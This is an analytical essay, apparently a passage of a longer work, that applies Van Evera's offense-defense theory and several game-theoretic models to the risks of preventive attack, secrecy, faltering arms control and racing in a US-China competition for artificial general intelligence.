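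Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also judged that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

Their variables suggest why. A state trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast, against a rival that can still retaliate at full strength. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and how much the state would lose by sharing it. It might also use AGI to find targets, carry out sabotage and weaken retaliation, which would make an attack look more effective and less dangerous to itself. If so, the risk of war could rise after a state wins the race. But a state whose lead keeps growing may see no need to attack, and AGI might not protect it from nuclear retaliation.

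The working paper discusses the risk of preventive *war*, while the revised abstract refers more broadly to preventive *attacks*. The difference matters because a government might try a cyberattack or limited sabotage that it did not expect to start a war, so such attempts could occur even if war is unlikely.

The revised paper finds the risk highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, states that are behind can expect to catch up. Clark concludes from this that teaching policymakers how powerful AI could become might make them more willing to attack.

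RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation, argues that uncertainty about what AGI will do could increase the pressure to attack. But leaders might also hesitate to take great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and bombing its data centers could lead to nuclear war. The researchers find it hard to imagine China or the United States taking that risk over activity that appears harmless.

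Rendall and colleagues do not rule out a preventive attack, however. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself at an accelerating pace. If so, skepticism about superintelligence may prevent war only until strong evidence appears, when leaders would have the least time to think. They cite Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, not Van Evera, for the historical link between feared decline and preventive war.

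A war over Taiwan is a more familiar danger. The island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Such a war could start over the island's status, with AI only raising the value of what each side could lose.

### The case for racing also implies a danger of war

Katzke and Futerman test the argument for racing by accepting two of its assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both are true, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project succeeded. They call such an attack "preemptive," but in Van Evera's terms it is preventive.

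China would have options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. It might try a cyberattack or a conventional strike in the hope that the fighting would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since players in a game do not risk their own cities.

They argue that the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if China did not understand the importance of superintelligence, did not know about American progress, or thought it had a good chance of winning. In the first case, the United States would have no Chinese rival to race against. In the second, it would have to hide its progress, but a project of that size would leave traces in energy use, construction and supply chains. In the third, the race would be so close that neither side could slow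 down for safety without falling behind.

Their argument rests on defensive realism, the view that states mainly seek security, for which they cite Jervis. *Against racing to AGI* also lists preventive war among the risks of a race. Neither work shows that a war is likely, since the assumptions may be wrong. But anyone who uses those assumptions to justify racing also has to accept that they imply a risk of war.

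Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. That result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. A government that was confident it could control superintelligence might value winning at far more than 2. It would then need to be much surer that its rival would hold back, or it might race regardless. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that shared risks, such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation.

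### Why China might prefer to follow

If China's leaders are content to copy American work, as Mueller suggests, they could steal a model instead of attacking. This could close much of the gap at little cost. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They add that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from inventing it.

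Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition this way and do not perceive a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They think applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and that open-source models, though less powerful, offer long-term advantages in winning users worldwide. A government with these beliefs has little reason to start a war to close a window.

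A strategy of following the leader works only if the leader's advantage grows slowly enough for others to catch up and its technology keeps spreading. If China can steal American advances, American racing helps China too. But if American security becomes good enough to prevent theft, China loses its cheapest way to keep up and may find an attack more attractive.

### Making an attack less attractive

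Governments can make a preventive attack less likely by reducing its chance of success, making it more harmful to the attacker, or making peace look safer to the state that is behind. Burdette and Demelash recommend building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that an attacker cannot stop AGI development by destroying a few sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare for whatever course AI takes, and to be able to counter a rival's new military capabilities, rather than concentrate on winning the race or slowing it down.

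Mazarr proposes reassurance as well as resilience. He suggests that China and the United States formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States show restraint in using new AI capabilities so that others have less reason to fear subjugation. These promises face the same commitment problem as any others, and Mazarr accepts that trust is too low for them to work alone. He would support them with better intelligence about Chinese progress and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind.

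Dispersing data centers would also weaken MAIM, because a state cannot deter a project it has no hope of sabotaging. Dispersal could conflict with efforts to prevent theft, too. Katzke and Futerman expect extreme security measures to concentrate a project in fewer places, which would make it harder to steal from but easier to destroy in a single attack.

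## Secrecy, faits accomplis and arms racing in AI competition

A government that fears theft or attack has a reason to hide its AI projects. Van Evera expects more of this secrecy when conquest is easy (explanation H), along with more faits accomplis (F), fewer agreements (G) and faster arms races (I). All four appear in the debate about AI, but there they often have causes unrelated to conquest.

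### Secrecy

When conquest is easy, a leaked secret could lead to a state's destruction, so governments hide their plans and forces. Van Evera thinks this secrecy leads to war in several ways. Rivals underestimate each other, so both expect to win. An attacker can prepare without the victim noticing. A state that learns late of a rival's buildup reacts late, which gives the rival a window of opportunity to attack. And because few people know about a policy, few can point out its mistakes.

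Hidden AI projects could have all of these effects. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. A secret project would also have fewer people able to challenge mistaken beliefs about the rival's progress or the AI system's safety.

Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) explains how secrecy can lead to preventive war. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make, not from economic growth. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and peace holds. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete the shift in secret. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

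Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if a country's secret weapons project succeeded, and 30 units if it launched an attack certain to stop the project. The rival expects to lose less by attacking if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that the project exists. If its estimates are accurate, up to seven in ten of the attacks it makes near that threshold would hit a country that had no secret project.

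Debs and Monteiro wrote about military investment in general, and their argument doesn't apply neatly to AI. Outsiders can see data centers but not what runs inside them. The peaceful outcome in their argument also depends on a credible threat of attack, which a state may be unable to make if it would have to hit hundreds of targets in a nuclear-armed rival.

AI secrets are also hard to keep. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and revealed little about its methods. But Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies hide their methods from commercial competitors too, so secrecy about AI doesn't by itself show that anyone fears conquest.

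The collection by Kreps and colleagues includes opposing views from two contributors on whether faster progress would make this uncertainty less dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments don't know what their rivals can do or what they would fight over. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She hopes that AGI would then reduce misunderstanding, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade.

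Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed is the danger. He notes that companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but now typically give outside testers a few days or weeks. He expects governments to face the same pressure to move quickly as they adopt AI for national security. One result could be a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene.

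Their disagreement is largely about transparency. Kreps assumes that governments can roughly follow their rivals' progress through published tests and how much computing power they use. Van Evera's theory suggests that this will get harder as AGI approaches, because leaders who expect AGI to be decisive will hide more. Kreps accepts that a state could lose out if it opened up and its rival did not. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that she and Brundage describe.

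Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. If that forecast is right, the ambiguous period may be short even without anyone deliberately speeding up AI development, which weakens the case for doing so.

### Faits accomplis

Van Evera calls a fait accompli a halfway step to war. The state that makes it cannot back down without losing face, and it counts on the others to give way. If they refuse, a fight is hard to avoid. Easy conquest makes the tactic more tempting, because leaders who fear for their survival care more about winning disputes than about avoiding violence. Easy conquest also makes other states quicker to fight back, because the winner could use its gains to threaten them next.

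AI could help a state seize a small piece of disputed territory, such as an island, before anyone could respond. This could happen even if, as Fearon argues, nuclear powers remain very hard to conquer. Such a seizure fits Van Evera's definition of a fait accompli well, since the victim and its allies would have to accept the loss or fight to reverse it.

Unveiling a finished AI system fits Van Evera's account of faits accomplis less well. If the system gave its owner overwhelming power, rivals would be unable to resist and would submit rather than go to war. If it gave its owner less power, rivals could still fight, but it isn't clear what they would be trying to reverse. Unlike a seized island, software can be copied, so a state cannot convincingly give it up.

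The unveiling would not take anything from anyone, either. Arbel and Tokson argue that a state could turn a lead into a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent subordination. Each of these would be a further step, and a rival still able to fight might do so then.

Debs and Monteiro use "fait accompli" more broadly, to mean a shift in power that a state completes before others detect it. A secretly built AI system would fit their usage. In their argument, though, a state attacks because it fears that a fait accompli is coming, so the danger is greatest before the system is revealed.

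### Negotiation and verification

Easy conquest makes agreements harder to reach because states gain more by cheating and so trust each other's promises less. They also bargain harder, since even a small advantage for the other side could be dangerous. Agreements need closer verification because small violations matter more, but states' greater secrecy makes verification harder.

If leaders thought that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, the gain from one undeclared training run might be enough to justify cheating on an agreement to slow down.

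Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, but for a different reason. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, and both sectors use AI throughout. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but to check what an AI model is for, they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it. That could expose military weaknesses and industrial secrets. This obstacle to arms control would exist even if conquest were very hard.

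One proposal is that governments should stop trying to control AI itself and instead keep its military uses distinguishable from civilian ones. Governments have created such distinctions before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while civilian agencies kept launching large liquid-fueled rockets above ground, so observers could easily tell the two apart.

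Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and AI companies make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Its members would put verifiable watermarks in military AI systems, run them on distinct hardware or develop them on isolated networks, and accept regular audits. Members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same standards. Companies might join to gain access to government customers or to avoid being excluded. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost companies $600 million a year.

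A watermark can show that a system is military, but the lack of one doesn't prove that a system is civilian. So auditors would have to inspect the civilian sector to catch cheating, which is the kind of intrusion Vaynman and Volpe want to avoid.

They also state three conditions under which a cartel could work. AGI must not give the first state to build it a massive advantage in eliminating its adversaries, states must not make large or lasting gains by blurring the line between military and civilian technology, and the rules must not expose companies' private information in damaging ways. Under the first two conditions, a state would gain little by cheating, so Van Evera would also expect agreements to be easier to reach. If leaders believe that AGI would let its owner disarm a rival, the cartel would probably fail.

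Brundage is more hopeful about inspections. Training the most advanced AI takes large numbers of specialized chips, which come from a few manufacturers, and big data centers that use a lot of energy. He thinks inspectors could track this hardware under a system modeled on nuclear and chemical inspections. But he acknowledges that owners can hide who controls the chips, that what the chips are doing is hard to verify, and that better algorithms let a state achieve more with the same number of chips. A limit on hardware would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on what AI can do.

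In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The agreement restricts one use of AI but doesn't limit the pace of its development. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that the superpowers still lacked strategies and procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war once AI becomes more advanced than people. They also doubted that every nuclear power would keep humans in control of launch decisions.

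### Is it an arms race?

Van Evera gives seven reasons why states build larger forces when conquest is easy. They apply to AI unevenly.

| Why easy conquest makes states arm more | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|
| They can use each gain to make further gains | Yes, if AI speeds up AI research, but less so if rivals can copy each advance |
| Other states' forces are more threatening | Yes for drones and cyberweapons, but not for most commercial AI |
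| They expect war | Mainly for military AI, since companies invest whether or not they expect a war |
| The opening phase of a war is more decisive, so they need forces ready in advance | Yes, if automated combat leaves no time to catch up |
| Rivals buy more offensive forces, which look aggressive | Partly, and civilian AI can look threatening too |
| Secrecy makes them prepare for the worst case | Yes, because outsiders cannot easily count or test a rival's AI |
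| They reach fewer arms control agreements | Yes, but partly because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart |

The first reason depends on whether AI can rapidly improve itself. Arbel and Tokson accept that such self-improvement could make a lead last, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to slow it. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a much faster takeoff more seriously.

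Van Evera warns that armed forces with a monopoly on military information exaggerate threats, which leads states to overspend. Companies, rather than armed forces, hold much of the information about advanced AI. Karl Mueller observes that companies and individuals have strong incentives to oversell what AGI will do, because this attracts investment. A government that relies on their marketing claims could therefore prepare for the worst case.

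The profit motive is a larger problem for the comparison between AI competition and arms racing. Van Evera predicts that arms racing would nearly stop if defenders had a strong advantage and everyone had perfect information. Even then, companies would keep competing over AI because they would still want customers. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. Heavy investment in AI is therefore weak evidence that national leaders think conquest is easy.

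Paul Scharre rejected the arms-race label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. He also applied political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. One estimate put American defense spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

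That figure is old, and it measures AI's share of the budget, while Wallace's test concerns growth. It still shows that AI spending was too small in 2020 to raise total military spending at the rate the definition requires. Including private investment would make the race look bigger but less military.

Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. He still saw serious risks, especially that militaries would skip tests to field AI before their rivals. While developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft, the American program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect because of schedule pressure. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

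Van Evera thinks arms races are dangerous because they open windows of opportunity and vulnerability, and because rapid change makes relative power hard to judge. Commercial AI could have both effects without raising military spending, so his theory does not depend on whether AI competition is called an arms race.

Talking about a race could also help create one. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent, and therefore as a reason to invest more. They trace this to the language of policymakers such as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who has said of military AI that "speed wins."

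### Two models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to examine when two identical, self-interested countries would choose to race. Each can develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The winner receives *A* and the loser a smaller amount *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls from one half to *x*.

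A country gains by accelerating alone if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and *x* is 25 percent. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Cost of added risk | Both careful | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. When the cost is 30, mutual caution is stable because neither country wants to accelerate alone. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating.

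Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries invest repeatedly until AGI arrives. Caution is easier to sustain if it brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is probably far away, because a country that breaks an agreement then has more to lose. Each side must also be able to detect cheating. Root's one-shot game ends in mutual sabotage, and Root finds that repetition makes competition worse.

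Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In their model, states can differ in ability, and each chooses to race or to pause. They assume that a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, based on surveys of AI researchers. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1, and the results depend on how bad a loss of control would be by comparison.

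For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Situation | Cost of catastrophe above which a mutual pause is stable | Cost above which a state should pause whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

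A leader who considers losing control of AI ten times as bad as winning is good would therefore pause in every row. Abraham and colleagues never get this result, however harmful they assume losing control to be. In their model, one accelerating country exposes both to the full harm, so its rival has no reason to hold back. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a state that pauses makes the world safer even if its rival races.

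If the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the weaker state races to catch up. The authors call this outcome "Subversion."

Two features of the model may make pausing look easier than it is. A state that pauses can still win, so "pause" means developing superintelligence more slowly and carefully. Roussel and colleagues also link how much speed a state gains by racing with how much risk it takes, which excludes cases where a state could gain a large lead by taking a small risk.

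They argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing evidence such as the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety. But President Trump rescinded that order soon after taking office in 2025. Public concern may be growing without changing how the American government weighs the risk.

Both models take the winner's advantage as given. Van Evera's theory suggests that it depends partly on whether the loser could still defend itself. If it could, coming second would be less harmful, which both models show makes restraint easier. Leaders have more reason to race if they think the loser would be open to conquest.

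### Could one side's lead keep the peace?

Many American officials draw a different lesson, that the United States should stay ahead. Some history supports this view. Scharre notes that China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and Europe about a quarter. By 1900, after Europe industrialized, its share had risen to 62 percent and China's had fallen to 6 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

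Van Evera also allows that offensive strength can sometimes prevent war if it belongs only to a status quo power, a state content with the existing order. Such a power may need offensive forces to protect others, as France needed them to defend Czechoslovakia and Poland in 1938–39. An American lead in AI that helped defend Taiwan could serve a similar purpose.

Offensive strength may also deter an aggressor more than provoke it, but only under three conditions that Van Evera thinks are rarely met. The aggressor must know that its own behavior provoked the status quo power's hostility, must know that the status quo power has no deep-seated aggressive aims, and must be unable to remove the threat by force.

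Applying these conditions to AI means treating the United States as the status quo power and China as the potential aggressor, which Beijing would presumably dispute. American policy makes the provocation condition harder to meet. The White House's 2025 AI plan sets "dominance" as its goal, and a country that seeks dominance for its own sake does not appear to be responding to Chinese behavior.

China would also have to believe that the United States would not abuse its lead. Mueller agrees that this would solve the problem of a preventive Chinese attack but considers it an ambitious hope at present. Governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions, and they trust actions more than words.

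The United States comes closest to meeting the condition about force, because its AI industry is large and spread out and a serious attack on it would risk nuclear retaliation. But rivals could still shrink its lead through theft and copying, and Van Evera's exception applies only while one side has the advantage.

The conditions also conflict. Mueller points out that a country can reassure a rival by leaving itself vulnerable to punishment, but protecting its AI industry from attack reduces that vulnerability. As the United States makes its lead safer, China has to rely more on American promises.
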